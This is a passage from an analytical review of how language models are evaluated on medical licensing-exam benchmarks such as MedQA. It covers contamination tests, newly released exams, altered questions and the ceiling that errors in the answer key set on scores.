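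Nananukul and Kejriwal ran a similar test on twelve models in 2026, with 180 questions from MedQA and two other medical sets. Each model completed the text of every question twice, once with a prompt that named the source dataset and once with a prompt that identified the text only as a medical exam question. Naming the dataset should help a model that has memorised it. The average overlap with the true wording was 22.4 on a 100-point scale with the name and 22.3 without it. Of the 2,160 completions in each condition, 10 were near-verbatim with the name and 4 without it.

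### Guessing a hidden option

Another method hides one of the wrong options and asks the model to fill it in. Someone who knows the medicine can work out the correct answer but has little basis for guessing the exact wording of a wrong one. According to Nananukul and Kejriwal, an earlier study found that GPT-4 produced the exact wording for 57% of the MMLU questions it was given.

Reddy M and Karmakar tested whether six newer models could reproduce hidden answer options from their sample of 513 MMLU questions. On average, the models reproduced 14.2% of the options exactly and got at least half the words right in 45.8%. The researchers also removed one long word from each question, which the models supplied 47.4% of the time. They counted a question as contaminated if a model passed either test, and by that measure an average of 72.5% of the questions were contaminated. They concluded that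 the models had memorised most of the sample.

That conclusion is too strong. Language models are trained to predict missing words from context, so a model could have a high success rate without having seen the question. Distractors are often predictable too. If three of the options are causes of urinary infection, the fourth probably is as well. One of the six models, DeepSeek-R1, never reproduced an option or a word exactly but had the highest rate of partial matches, 76.6%. The researchers interpreted this as an unusual kind of memorisation. A simpler explanation is that R1 wrote extra text around its answers, which would prevent exact matches and make partial ones more likely.

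A tester needs questions that the model can't have seen to separate memory from good guessing. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) compared newly generated questions with older public ones in machine learning and finance. Three models correctly guessed hidden options much less often on the new questions. This suggests that exposure explains some of the correct guesses on the older questions, unless the new questions had less predictable options.

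A tester can also use a model that can't have seen the questions as a control. *Measuring Pretraining Contamination in Public Medical Vision-Language Benchmarks* (2026) did this with medical image questions. Several medical models showed apparent signs of contamination on one test, but so did an older non-medical model that was very unlikely to have had the same training data. Without this comparison, the researchers could have wrongly reported contamination.

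### Three versions of the same medical questions

Nananukul and Kejriwal's study of November 2026 is the most detailed attempt so far to connect familiarity with medical exam scores. They gave fourteen models from six providers 3,076 questions: the 1,273 in MedQA's test split, 1,000 from MedMCQA, 500 from PubMedQA and 303 from MedBullets, a set from one of the websites that had supplied MedQA. They used three settings:

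1. The model sees the question and its options, as in an ordinary test.
2. The model sees the question without the options and writes its own answer.
3. The model sees only the options, along with the type of exam, and tries to rebuild the question.

They left PubMedQA out of the second and third settings because its options are always yes, no and maybe, which left 2,576 questions. Their main analysis covers twelve of the fourteen models, a smaller and a larger one from each provider. Claude Sonnet 5, an Anthropic model that was not among the fourteen, judged whether each written answer matched the answer key and whether each rebuilt question tested the same thing as the original.

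The table gives the MedQA results for six of the models and the average for all twelve.

| Model | With options | Without options | Questions rebuilt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 94.7% | 76.5% | 29.1% |
| Qwen 3.7 Plus | 94.7% | 70.2% | 30.3% |
| MedGemma 27B | 92.0% | 56.1% | 19.3% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 91.9% | 55.2% | 15.4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 89.9% | 60.8% | 18.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.5% | 35.1% | 9.3% |
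| Average of twelve | 88.0% | 59.3% | 20.0% |

### Without the answer options

Withholding the answer options cut mean accuracy across the three question sets from 82.3% to 50.9%. Every model lost at least 23 points. The two medical models lost the most, 40.0 points for MedGemma 4B and 37.6 for MedGemma 27B. GPT-5.6 Luna and Qwen 3.7 Plus tied on MedQA with the options, but Luna scored 6 points higher without them.

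Nananukul and Kejriwal conclude that a substantial part of a multiple-choice score comes from using the options, either to rule out wrong answers or to recognise the right one. But some of the drop has other causes. Some questions can't be answered without their options. One MedMCQA question reads, "In mandibular primary second molar the true statement is", and without the options there is no way to know which true statement the examiners wanted. The judge also compared each answer with a single recorded phrase, so a different but defensible answer could count as wrong. Doctors did not take the open version, so the study doesn't measure how many points a human would lose.

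At least one model also reasoned less when the answer options were removed. Qwen 3.5 9B, whose 37-point drop was the largest among the general models, used about 5,700 tokens per question with the options and about 530 without them. Those counts include the prompt, but the supplementary material indicates that the model's reasoning mode was on in the multiple-choice test. Shorter reasoning therefore probably explains some of the drop.

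GPT-5.6 Luna's score on MedQA fell from 94.7% to 76.5% without the answer options, which suggests that memorised answers don't explain most of the original score. A model that had memorised a question together with its answer should do about as well without the options. A weaker kind of memory could still have helped if the model recognised the right option but couldn't produce it unaided.

### What rebuilding a question shows

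The best models reconstructed about a quarter of the questions when given only the answer options. The rate was 26.8% for Qwen 3.7 Plus, 25.9% for GPT-5.6 Luna and 9.3% for Llama 3.1 8B. Across the models, the rate had a correlation of 0.87 with multiple-choice accuracy. This could be because the higher-scoring models had memorised more questions, or because they were better in general, including at inferring a question from its options.

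In the chlamydia example, the options are *Chlamydia trachomatis*, lupus, *Mycobacterium tuberculosis* and *Treponema pallidum*. A doctor who saw only those four might well guess that the question was about a sexually active patient with urinary symptoms. That guess could count as successfully rebuilding the question, because the judge looked for the same tested knowledge rather than the same wording. Only a detail such as the trip to Cancún would suggest that the model had memorized the question.

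Nananukul and Kejriwal had two runs of another Anthropic model, Claude Opus 5.5, check 120 accepted rebuilds for distinctive details of the original questions. Neither run found any, and both rated 107 of the rebuilds as inferable from the options and ordinary textbook knowledge. This check is weak because the prompt for the rebuilds had told the models to write a minimal question and not to invent patient details.

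The researchers then compared each model's accuracy on the questions it could rebuild with its accuracy on the rest. These are the averages for the twelve models:

| Setting | Questions rebuilt | Other questions | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| With options | 88.4% | 81.0% | 7.4 points |
| Without options | 62.9% | 48.4% | 14.5 points |

The gap in scores between the rebuilt questions and the others nearly doubles without the answer options, but this may not mean that memory matters more there, because scores near the top of the scale have little room to differ. Odds, the number of right answers for each wrong one, are less affected by this limit. With the options, the odds are about 7.6 on the rebuilt questions and 4.3 on the others. Without them, the odds are 1.7 and 0.94. The ratio is about 1.8 in both cases. Nananukul and Kejriwal acknowledge in their supplement that the doubling disappears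 on the odds scale.

Question difficulty could also produce both gaps. A question about a classic disease with familiar distractors is easy to answer and easy to rebuild, even for a model that has never seen it. To remove this effect, the researchers compared different models on the same question. If memory helped, the models that rebuilt a question should have answered it correctly more often than those that could not. The odds ratio was only 1.07, where 1 means no difference, and chance could easily explain a difference that small. This is the study's best evidence that familiarity, as measured by rebuilding, adds little to the score. The comparison could still miss questions whose answers all twelve models had memorised, since those would show no difference between models.

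Question difficulty may also explain a finding that seems to be evidence against contamination. On questions that only the larger model in a pair answered correctly, the larger models' rebuild rate was 6.5 points below their average. Memorisation should have raised that rate, but questions the smaller model got wrong are probably harder than average, and harder questions are harder to rebuild.

### The AI judge and the missing control

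The rebuilding results depend on Claude Sonnet 5's judgement. Nananukul and Kejriwal tested it on pairs of questions for which they knew the correct verdict. It accepted 119 of 120 paraphrases of real questions and rejected all 156 deliberate mismatches. On 93.3% of a broader set of 519 pairs, which included short questions on related facts, it gave the same verdict as Claude Opus 5.5. It missed 16% of the matches and accepted 4% of the non-matches. If it made the same errors on the models' own rebuilds, the true rate for Qwen 3.7 Plus would be about 28% instead of 27%.

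Two models from the same company may miss the same errors, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than agreement with a human. The only human reviewer, a licensed veterinarian, checked 50 of the judge's verdicts on written answers and none on rebuilt questions. The reviewer agreed with 49 and called the other borderline.

The newly written questions that Nananukul and Kejriwal call a negative control tested the judge, not the fourteen models. A more informative control would show the models only the answer options from new exam questions and count how many of the questions they rebuild. If Qwen 3.7 Plus rebuilt a quarter of those too, its 26.8% on the public questions would not be evidence of memorization. If it rebuilt only 5%, most of its successes on the public questions would probably come from having seen them.

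### Exams from after the training data

Researchers can avoid having to detect memorised questions by testing a model on an exam released after its training ended, provided that the model can't look up the questions during the test. OpenAI's o1-preview scored 98.2% on a Japanese exam of this kind. In 2026, researchers published results for newer models on new exams from Spain and Brazil.

Spain holds parallel national exams for specialty training in medicine, nursing, psychology and pharmacy. García-Hidalgo (2026) tested twelve configurations on the January 2026 exams, using GPT-5.2 at three levels of reasoning effort and three sizes of Claude 4.5, each with two prompts. The best configuration got 795 of 839 questions right, or 94.8%. That score is a little inflated because it is the best of twelve single runs, but the others scored nearly as high. All twelve got the same 81% of questions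 right.

In *Frontier Large Language Models on the 2026 Spanish MIR Examination*, Carpio Salmerón, Carazo-Casas and colleagues (2026) report that they ran the models on that round's medical exam on 27 January 2026, two days after the questions came out. GPT-5.2 at high effort got 199 of 200 right. A panel of 51 teachers from a preparation company scored 194, and the average candidate scored 131.

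A model's training data must predate its release, even if the exact cutoff is unknown. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 in 2025, and Anthropic released the Claude 4.5 models the same year, so none of them can have trained on the January 2026 questions. They could still have found answers through web search, because provisional answers were public by the time of the test. Carpio Salmerón and colleagues turned off internet access for the 24 questions with images. For the 176 text questions, they say only that no model received the official answers. They sent those questions through the companies' programming interfaces, where models normally search the web only if the tester enables it, so the models are unlikely to have looked up the answers. The result of 795 out of 839 also depends on the assumption that web search was off.

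The Brazilian test had stricter controls. In *Performance of Large Language Models on the Brazilian National Medical Education Examination* (2026), each model answered 99 valid questions five times, with the questions and options in a new order each time. The researchers disabled web browsing and other tools for every model.

| Model | Score on the Brazilian exam |
|---|---|
| Charcot | 97.0% |
| GPT-5 | 94.3% |
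| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 93.9% |
| GPT-4o | 90.9% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 82.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 73.7% |

It is less certain that this exam was new to the models. The researchers call it the 2026 exam, but they submitted their paper on 20 December 2025, so the questions must have been public by then. The paper doesn't list the models' training cutoffs. OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024 and GPT-5 in August 2025, so GPT-4o is less likely to have seen the questions in training. Prior exposure is hardest to rule out for Charcot, a Brazilian medical system, because its maker, Voa Health, doesn't disclose what the system was trained on or whether it retrieves stored documents. Voa Health also funded the study, and three of the researchers own shares in the company.

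The models' responses to question 77 are direct evidence that they had not simply learned the published answers. All ten main models chose B in every run, whereas a model that had memorised the preliminary answer key would have chosen D. The exam authority later changed the key to B.

*LiveMedBench* tested whether models scored lower on medical cases from after their training cutoffs, using a model's release date where the developer hadn't disclosed its cutoff. Of 38 models, 32 did worse on the newer cases than on the whole set, but the largest drop was only 3.99%. Contamination could explain these drops, but so could changes in medical knowledge since the models were trained.

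### How much contamination can explain

Nananukul and Kejriwal's results allow a rough calculation. If *r* is the share of questions that a model can rebuild, and *g* is the gap in its accuracy between those questions and the rest, familiarity adds

*r* × *g*

to its score, assuming that familiarity causes the whole gap. For Qwen 3.7 Plus, that is 0.268 × 6.0, or 1.6 points. The average over the twelve models is 1.3 points. Since question difficulty seems to account for most of the gap, the true contribution of rebuildable questions is probably smaller. On the other hand, the calculation leaves out questions whose answers a model had memorised but which it couldn't rebuild.

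Scores on new exams limit how much contamination could have raised MedQA scores. The best models scored between 94% and 99% on the Spanish and Brazilian exams, about the same as on MedQA. If 20 points of their MedQA scores had come from memorised questions, the models should have done far worse on exams they hadn't seen, unless those exams were much easier. Because the exams differ in difficulty, this comparison can't measure an effect of a few points. A reasonable estimate is that contamination adds between 0 and about 5 points to the leading models' MedQA scores, which is less than a tenth of the rise from 36.7% to 96%.

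The estimate is less certain for weaker models. GPT-OSS 120B scored about 91% on MedQA in two separate tests but 82.2% on the Brazilian questions, while GPT-5 fell only from 96.3% to 94.3%. The smaller model may have depended more on familiar questions, or had more trouble with Portuguese and Brazilian treatment guidelines. A few points also make a large difference in rankings, since only 0.64 points separated first from tenth place on Vals AI's final MedQA leaderboard.

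Models cannot have memorised the questions in a new exam, but those questions still follow old conventions. Carpio Salmerón and colleagues note that their exam probably overlaps in content with earlier exams, and that practice with similar questions may have helped the models. For example, a question about chlamydia will usually mention a new sexual partner, pain on urination and a negative routine culture. A model that has read hundreds of such cases can answer a new one by recognising the combination. It might do much worse with a patient who leaves out the new partner and mentions three unrelated complaints.

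García-Hidalgo found signs that the models might approach the questions differently from human candidates. How hard a question was for candidates correlated only moderately with how hard it was for the models, at 0.40, while a simulation in which the models were simply stronger candidates predicted 0.63. Crude tricks with the wording don't explain the scores. Always choosing the longest option would have earned 34.6%, and a program that used several such surface features did no better. Recognising a typical presentation is harder to separate from medical knowledge, because doctors rely on it too.

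## Changing the questions to test reasoning, 2024 to 2026

Since 2024, researchers have altered exam questions to break the conventions that even new exams follow. If a score reflects medical understanding, it should barely fall when the medical content stays intact, and it should drop to the level of guessing when that content is removed. Without the answer options, for example, the models that Nananukul and Kejriwal tested scored 31 points lower on average.

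An altered question may also be harder than the original. If doctors also lose 20 points on the new version, the same loss by a model doesn't show that it reasons worse than they do. Few of these studies tested doctors, so the drops they report may partly reflect harder questions.

### An organ that does not exist

Griot and colleagues based their questions on an imaginary organ, the Glianorex, instead of real medicine. A physician on the project wrote a short account of the organ's anatomy, hormones, diseases and diagnostic tests. GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each expanded the account into a textbook of about 35,000 words, then used it to write four-option questions in the style of the USMLE. Together the two models produced 488 questions in English, which they also translated into French.

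Two physicians who had recently taken at least one step of the USMLE tried 100 of the English questions without seeing the textbooks. Each scored 27%, about the score expected from guessing. The language models, also without the textbooks, averaged 63.8%.

To find out how, Griot and colleagues ran further tests on DeepSeek-V3. It scored 70.1% when it answered directly and 70.3% when it reasoned first. When the researchers showed it only the four options, without the question, it still scored 46.5%, so about half of its advantage over guessing came from the options alone. In its written reasoning, it sometimes chose an option with very specific wording when the others were generic, because such answers tend to be right on exams. It also applied facts about real autoimmune diseases to the invented ones, which led it to wrong answers more often than to right ones.

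Language models wrote the questions, and a model that writes a correct answer from a textbook and then makes up three wrong ones may leave traces in the wording that another model can detect. The team shuffled the options, used two different models as writers and found that DeepSeek-V3 did not favour longer answers. The researchers also argue that leftover traces can't explain the whole gap, given how badly the physicians did. But traces that only language models detect would also produce high scores for models and chance scores for people. The comparison group was also small, with only two physicians, who reported that they had resorted to guessing. The 64% therefore shows that models can exploit the wording of machine-written questions, but not how much they gain this way on MedQA, where humans probably wrote most of the questions.

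Models that did well on MedQA also tended to do well on the Glianorex questions, with MedQA scores accounting for about 60% of the variation in English Glianorex scores. Meerkat-7B, the small model trained only on exam questions, beat its base model on the English version but not on the French one. Medical knowledge could hardly help with these questions, so Meerkat-7B must have learned some exam technique to do better in English.

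However, most models scored close together on the Glianorex questions, and GPT-3.5 was almost level with some newer models. On MedQA, GPT-3.5 had scored nearly 28 points below GPT-4. If skill with answer options had produced most of that gap, a similar gap should have appeared on the Glianorex questions, where little else could help.

### Replacing the correct answer

Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, took 100 MedQA questions and replaced the correct answer in each with "None of the other answers", leaving the medical content otherwise unchanged. A clinician then checked whether the new option was the right choice, and 68 questions passed.

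In the chlamydia question, the change would leave these options for the most likely cause of the man's symptoms: (A) none of the other answers, (B) lupus, (C) *Mycobacterium tuberculosis* and (D) *Treponema pallidum* (syphilis). Suppose a model gives chlamydia a probability of 80%, other unlisted causes 10%, tuberculosis 6%, syphilis 3% and lupus 1%. To answer the original question, it only has to rank chlamydia above the other three options.

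In the altered question, a model that only compares the listed diseases will choose tuberculosis, which is twice as likely as syphilis. To answer correctly, it must either identify chlamydia without seeing it listed or rule out tuberculosis as too poor a fit for the case. The probability of "none" is then 90%. The facts of the case are the same, but the model now has to decide whether any option is good enough instead of picking the best one.

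People may also find a question harder when its correct answer is removed, especially if it asks for the "most likely" cause or the "most appropriate" treatment, since one of the remaining options is always the best of those listed. *Top AI models fail spectacularly when faced with slightly altered medical questions* (Dolan, 2025) describes one of the study's examples, a newborn with an inward-turning foot. The condition usually corrects itself, so the original answer was "Reassurance". Without that option, a candidate has to reject every treatment on the list, although candidates normally get credit for choosing one.

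Bedi and colleagues gave six models both versions of the 68 questions and asked them to reason before answering.

| Model | Original questions | Altered questions | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 63 of 68 (92.6%) | 57 of 68 (83.8%) | 8.8 points |
| o3-mini | 65 of 68 (95.6%) | 54 of 68 (79.4%) | 16.2 points |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 55 of 68 (80.9%) | 29 of 68 (42.6%) | 38.2 points |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o lost between 26 and 37 points, though the paper's text and table differ on how much each model lost. The researchers concluded that the models were more brittle than their benchmark scores suggest, and that a model that reasoned through the questions would have kept its score.

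The scores of the two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, fell much less than those of the other four. The Decoder's *LLMs struggle with clinical reasoning and are just matching patterns, study finds* took this as a sign that models could become more robust, and noted that the study had left out the newest reasoning models. DeepSeek-R1 led Llama by 12 points on the original questions and by 41 on the altered ones. If R1's advantage had come mainly from familiarity with MedQA's answers, removing those answers should have narrowed its lead.

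Another weakness of the test is that "None of the other answers" was correct in all 68 altered questions, so a program that always chose it would have scored 100%. A fair test also needs questions that offer "none" as a wrong option. *Decision and System One models in rheumatology* (2026) added "None of the above" to 70 diagnostic cases, and it was the right answer in 18 of them.

| Model | Chose "none" when it was right | Chose "none" when it was wrong |
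|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 4 of 18 | 0 of 52 |
| Microsoft-Decision-1 | 3 of 18 | 2 of 52 |
| Laya | 9 of 18 | 32 of 52 |

Laya scored more than twice as high as GPT-6 Luna on the 18 cases where the diagnosis was missing, but its answers to the other 52 show that it was choosing "none" more or less indiscriminately.

### Altered Polish exams

Lasik, Pokrywka and colleagues (2026), in *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams*, worked on a far larger scale. They collected 38,431 questions from Polish exams for doctors, dentists, pharmacists and laboratory diagnosticians, including official English versions of some exams. They were able to alter 68% of the questions, and they tested 21 models that anyone can download. Three of the changes kept a fixed list to choose from:

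- Some questions list numbered statements and offer combinations such as "1 and 2" or "all of the above". The team removed the combinations, so the model had to name every true statement.
- Other questions have options such as "A and B are correct". The team removed these too, and the model had to pick every correct answer.
- In a third group, "none of the answers is correct" replaced the right answer, as in Bedi and colleagues' study.

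The best model, Qwen3.5 122B, lost about 28 points on the English exams and 31 on the Polish ones. Most of the other general models lost more. The table gives results for two of the changes on the English version of the final exam for medical graduates.

| Model | Statements: original | Statements: altered | "None" correct: original | "None" correct: altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 43.8% | 25.1% | 62.1% | 24.8% |
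| Llama 3.3 70B | 77.2% | 48.6% | 82.6% | 14.1% |
| MedGemma 27B | 70.1% | 13.7% | 76.4% | 14.5% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 74.9% | 29.4% | 77.9% | 29.8% |
| Qwen3.5 122B | 83.5% | 63.0% | 89.0% | 57.0% |

The change in format explains part of the drop in scores on the statement questions. One of the paper's examples lists three statements about complications of chemotherapy, of which 1 and 2 are true. The original options are "1, 2", "all of the above", "1, 3", "2 only" and "3 only". A candidate who knows that statement 1 is true and statement 3 is false can choose "1, 2" without knowing whether statement 2 is true. In the altered version, the candidate has to judge all three statements.

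If a model judges each statement correctly with probability *p*, and its mistakes are independent, its chance of getting all *n* statements right is

*p*ⁿ

A model that judges nine statements in ten correctly could get all four statements in a question right only about 66% of the time (0.9⁴, if its errors are independent), which is about what Qwen3.5 122B scored. The altered version is a better test of complete knowledge, but a low score on it doesn't mean that the original score came from tricks. Doctors would probably lose points too, but the study did not test them on the altered questions.

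Scores dropped more on the "none" questions, probably in part because of how the team collected answers. The team restricted the models' output to letters or numbers wherever it could, so the models could not write out their reasoning first. Llama 3.3 70B correctly chose "none" in 14.1% of these questions, compared with 42.6% in Bedi and colleagues' test, where it reasoned before answering. The questions also differed, so reasoning may not explain the whole gap.

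When "none" became the right answer, the score of one small medical model, MediPhi, rose from 33.5% to 61.0% on the Polish version of the same exam but fell from 63.5% to 20.1% on the English version. Lasik and colleagues attribute the Polish result to a bias towards the "none" option, the same problem that Laya had in the rheumatology cases.

The team also turned some questions into open ones, with no options, and had another model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, mark the answers. Qwen3.5 122B again did best, averaging 63.1% across the exams. That score may be slightly too high, because on 743 answers that medical experts also marked, the experts accepted 220 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro accepted 270.

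Lasik and colleagues conclude that standard multiple-choice scores do not reliably reflect medical competence. Their results show that a score depends heavily on the question format, but the study did not test the strongest commercial models or give Qwen3.5 time to reason.

### Turning a case into a conversation

An exam question gives the patient's history, examination and test results in one paragraph, whereas a doctor has to ask for them. Johri, Jeong and colleagues (2025), in *An evaluation framework for clinical use of large language models*, built a test called CRAFT-MD to measure the effect of this difference. They used 2,000 cases, 1,800 of them from MedQA. One language model played the patient and answered questions in everyday language, using the facts of the case. The model under test interviewed this patient until it gave a diagnosis, which it either chose from four options or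 wrote in its own words. A third model marked the written diagnoses, and medical experts checked a sample of the conversations.

| What the model received | GPT-3.5, with options | GPT-4, with options | GPT-3.5, no options | GPT-4, no options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The full written case | 65.7% | 82.0% | 37.5% | 48.6% |
| The patient's opening description only | 43.5% | 52.0% | 12.3% | 13.3% |
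| A full conversation | 46.7% | 62.7% | 16.9% | 26.4% |
| A written summary of that conversation | 50.7% | 66.9% | 17.4% | 27.2% |

On questions with answer options, GPT-4 scored 19.3 points lower when it had to interview the patient than when it read the written case. Putting the facts from the conversation into one paragraph (the summary row) recovered 4.2 points, so GPT-4 lost those points through difficulty in combining facts scattered over several replies. It probably lost the other 15.1 points because it didn't ask the questions that would have brought out the remaining facts in the written case. Asking the right questions is a real clinical skill, but MedQA was not designed to test it.

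The results also bear on whether the improvement from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 was real. Both models scored about 19 points lower in conversation than on the written cases, so the newer model was no less affected by the change. But GPT-4 kept almost all of its lead, which was 16.3 points on the written cases and 16.0 in conversation.

Sangwon, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Multi-AI Agent Framework for Interactive Neurosurgical Education and Evaluation*, repeated the method with GPT-4o and practice questions for the US neurosurgery boards. On 218 questions without images, GPT-4o's score fell from 89.0% to 60.9% with answer options and from 78.4% to 30.3% without them. Nearly three quarters of these cases included objective findings, such as scans or examination results, but GPT-4o asked for them in about a third of cases. In some cases the patient was barely conscious, but the simulated patient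 sometimes talked normally.

The researchers then added a second program that supplied test results on request, and GPT-4o's score without answer options rose from 30.3% to 61.8%. About two thirds of the drop therefore came from the design of the conversation and the model's failure to get objective findings from it. Much less came from an inability to use those findings.

This study also includes one of the few comparisons with humans. Ten neurosurgery residents each worked through eight questions, some with images. In conversations without answer options, the residents got 70.0% right and needed fewer exchanges than GPT-4o, which got 28.3%. With options, the residents and the model did about equally well. The sample is tiny and the gap was widest on image questions, but the results suggest that answer options help the model more than they help doctors in training.

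### Taking information away

Gu and colleagues made a wider range of changes, mainly to questions with images. Topol (2026) announced the study's publication in *Nature Medicine* on 26 June 2026, listing GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro among the models tested. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (Afrasyab, 2026) reports that the models could guess correctly with key inputs removed, but that small changes to the prompt could lead them to wrong answers. Newer models did only modestly better than older ones on the stricter tests.

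Afrasyab, a physician, applied the same approach to text, using different questions and four newer models: Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. On 100 MedQA questions, shuffling the options changed the scores of three of the models by less than 5 points, even allowing for chance. After Afrasyab deleted the correct option and added "None of the other answers is correct", GPT-5.5 chose a wrong option 12% of the time. Afrasyab had warned the models in the prompt that the answer might not be listed, and so regards this result as close to a best case.

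Afrasyab also cut off the second half of the last message in 50 medical conversations and checked whether the models noticed that something was missing. An audit of 33 of the shortened messages showed that such a change can easily go wrong. Fourteen were still answerable, and seven were requests for rewriting or administrative help, where uncertainty about a diagnosis was irrelevant. The marking was also uncertain. Four AI judges accepted between 66% and 84% of a sample of 50 responses as suitably cautious, while the stricter of two independent clinicians accepted 52%.

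### Whether newer models lose less

The "none" questions are the best for comparing results over time, because several groups have tested models of different ages on them. The table counts only questions for which "none" was the right answer.

| Model | Test | Number of questions | Chose "none" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | MedQA, spring 2025 | 68 | 43% |
| o3-mini | MedQA, spring 2025 | 68 | 79% |
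| DeepSeek-R1 | MedQA, spring 2025 | 68 | 84% |
| GPT-5.5 | MedQA, published July 2026 | 100 | 88% |
| GPT-6 Sol | MetaMedQA, September 2026 | 115 | 74% |
| GPT-6 Luna | Rheumatology cases, published October 2026 | 18 | 22% |

The GPT-6 Sol result comes from *Jev in Medicine* (Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho, 2026), which studied a model called Jev and used GPT-6 Sol for comparison. MetaMedQA extends MedQA with altered and unanswerable questions, and every question includes the options "None of the above" and "I don't know or cannot answer". GPT-6 Sol answered 94.6% of the ordinary questions correctly, so unlike Laya, it did not choose "None of the above" indiscriminately.

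Reasoning models did much better on the altered questions. The two in Bedi and colleagues' study got about 80% right, while the other four models got between 43% and 62%. All six models answered the same questions with the same prompting method, so the test setup can't explain the difference.

There is no clear sign of further progress since then. GPT-5.5's lead of 4 points over DeepSeek-R1 is within the margin of error, and its prompt contained a hint. GPT-6 Sol scored lower than R1, but on different questions with two extra options. GPT-6 Luna was tested on 18 specialist cases, where a listed disease may closely resemble the missing one. Nobody appears to have tested every generation of models on the same altered questions, which would show whether newer models do better.

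The size of the drop can also be misleading, because a weak model has fewer points to lose. On the altered English version of the Polish exam, Qwen3.5 9B lost 48 points on the "none" questions and the older Llama 3 8B lost 37. Qwen still scored higher, but its lead fell from 16 points on the original questions to 5 on the altered ones, so most of the apparent gain disappeared. The gain from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 remained when the models were tested in conversation, and the gain from Llama 3.3 70B to DeepSeek-R1 grew when the questions were changed.

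Even the newest models are still poor at recognising that a question has no answer. "I don't know or cannot answer" was the right choice for 162 of the MetaMedQA questions, 100 of them about a fictional organ. GPT-6 Sol chose it for only 8.6% of the 162, and these questions accounted for 148 of its 237 errors. It also gave a probability of at least 0.9 to 180 of its 237 wrong answers. The models had learned from exams with no penalty for wrong answers, where a candidate should always guess, and this may explain part of the result. Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho did not try to improve their prompts, so a clear instruction to abstain might have raised the 8.6%.

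## Errors in the answer key and claims of a perfect score, 2024 to 2026

Some of MedQA's original questions are flawed. A question may refer to a graph that the dataset leaves out, two options may be equally defensible, or the answer key may record the wrong option. These flaws mattered little when the best models scored 60% or 80%, but at 96% they could account for most of the remaining errors.

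They also put a ceiling on the score of a model that answers honestly. Let *b* be the share of flawed questions, *a* the model's accuracy on the sound ones, and *m* the share of flawed questions on which its answer matches the key anyway. Then

score = (1 − *b*) *a* + *b* *m*

If the key for the chlamydia question wrongly said syphilis, a model that understood the case would answer chlamydia and lose the point, so *m* would be 0 for questions of that kind. When a question has two defensible options, a model has about an even chance of matching the key. If the missing graph doesn't affect the answer, a good model will match the key nearly every time.

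### Physicians recheck MedQA

The most thorough check of MedQA's key came with Med-Gemini in 2024. Saab and colleagues recruited 18 primary care physicians in the United States and collected at least three independent ratings for each of the 1,273 test questions. A rating took a little over four minutes on average and had two steps:

1. The physician saw the question and its four options without the key, and selected every option that fitted, or none. The physician also noted whether the question referred to something missing, such as a figure or a lab result, and whether seeing it might change the answer.
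2. The physician then saw the recorded answer and could revise the selection.

A revised selection that still left out the recorded answer counted as a vote that the key was wrong, and one that contained more than one option counted as a vote that the question was ambiguous. The team withheld the key until the second step so that it would not influence what the physicians thought was missing.

The team combined the ratings by repeatedly drawing three at random for each question. Under the strict rule, a question counted as flawed only if all three ratings marked it as flawed.

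| Flaw | Share of questions | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Missing information | 3.8% | 48 |
| Wrong key | 2.9% | 37 |
| More than one right answer | 0.7% | 9 |
| Total | 7.4% | 94 |

MedQA is not unusually bad in this respect. Nananukul and Kejriwal cite an estimate that 6.49% of MMLU's questions contain errors.

Excluding the questions that all three votes marked as flawed raised Med-Gemini's score from 91.1% to 91.8%. When two of the three votes were enough, up to 20.9% of the questions were excluded and the score rose to 92.9%. The two rules exclude such different numbers of questions partly because a committee could include the same physician's rating more than once. If one of a question's three physicians found a flaw, 26% of the committees excluded the question under the majority rule, but under 4% did when the vote had to be unanimous.

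The strict rule raised Med-Gemini's score only slightly, because the model's answers had matched the key on more than four fifths of the roughly 90 excluded questions. Med-Gemini missed about 113 questions before the exclusions and about 97 afterwards, a difference of about 16.

Many of those matches are harmless. Excluding questions with missing information barely changed the score, which suggests that the remaining text was usually enough to find the answer. The matches with wrong keys are harder to explain. Even if all 16 misses were on the 37 wrongly keyed questions, Med-Gemini would still have matched the recorded answer on the other 21. It may have learned those answers in training or found them through its web search, or the physicians may have been mistaken about some of the keys.

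The physicians had reason to be unsure, since they were generalists answering questions from many specialties and the team did not ask them to look anything up. Their answers to the same question overlapped by only about 50% on average before they saw the key, and by about 75% afterwards. If the key reminded them of something they had forgotten, their later answers are the better guide to the quality of the questions. If they deferred to the key, they probably accepted some wrong answers in it, and 2.9% is too low.

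If these shares are accurate, a model with perfect medical knowledge would still miss every wrongly keyed question and half of the ambiguous ones. It would score nearly 97% if it could correctly answer all the questions with missing information, and about 94% if it had to guess on those. The leading scores on MedQA levelled off within that range, at around 96%. o1-preview's 96.0% corresponds to about 51 misses, and as many as 37 of them could be on wrongly keyed questions. In that case, it would have been right on nearly 99% of the other questions.

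### Questions that every model missed

In November 2026, Nananukul and Kejriwal approached the problem by starting with the models' answers instead. In their main analysis, all twelve models were right on the same 1,448 of the 3,076 questions and wrong on the same 107.

| Question set | All twelve wrong | All twelve right |
|---|---|---|
| PubMedQA | 42 of 500 (8.4%) | 286 of 500 (57%) |
| MedMCQA | 48 of 1,000 (4.8%) | 395 of 1,000 (40%) |
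| MedBullets | 5 of 303 (1.7%) | 99 of 303 (33%) |
| MedQA | 12 of 1,273 (0.9%) | 668 of 1,273 (52%) |

On 94 of the 107 questions (88%), at least eight models chose the same answer, and it was not the one in the key. If twelve models picked at random among three wrong options, at least eight would agree on about 6% of questions. With only two wrong options, as in PubMedQA, the figure would be about 39%. Such agreement is a reason to check the key but doesn't prove it wrong, because test writers try to make wrong options plausible and models trained on similar text can share a mistake.

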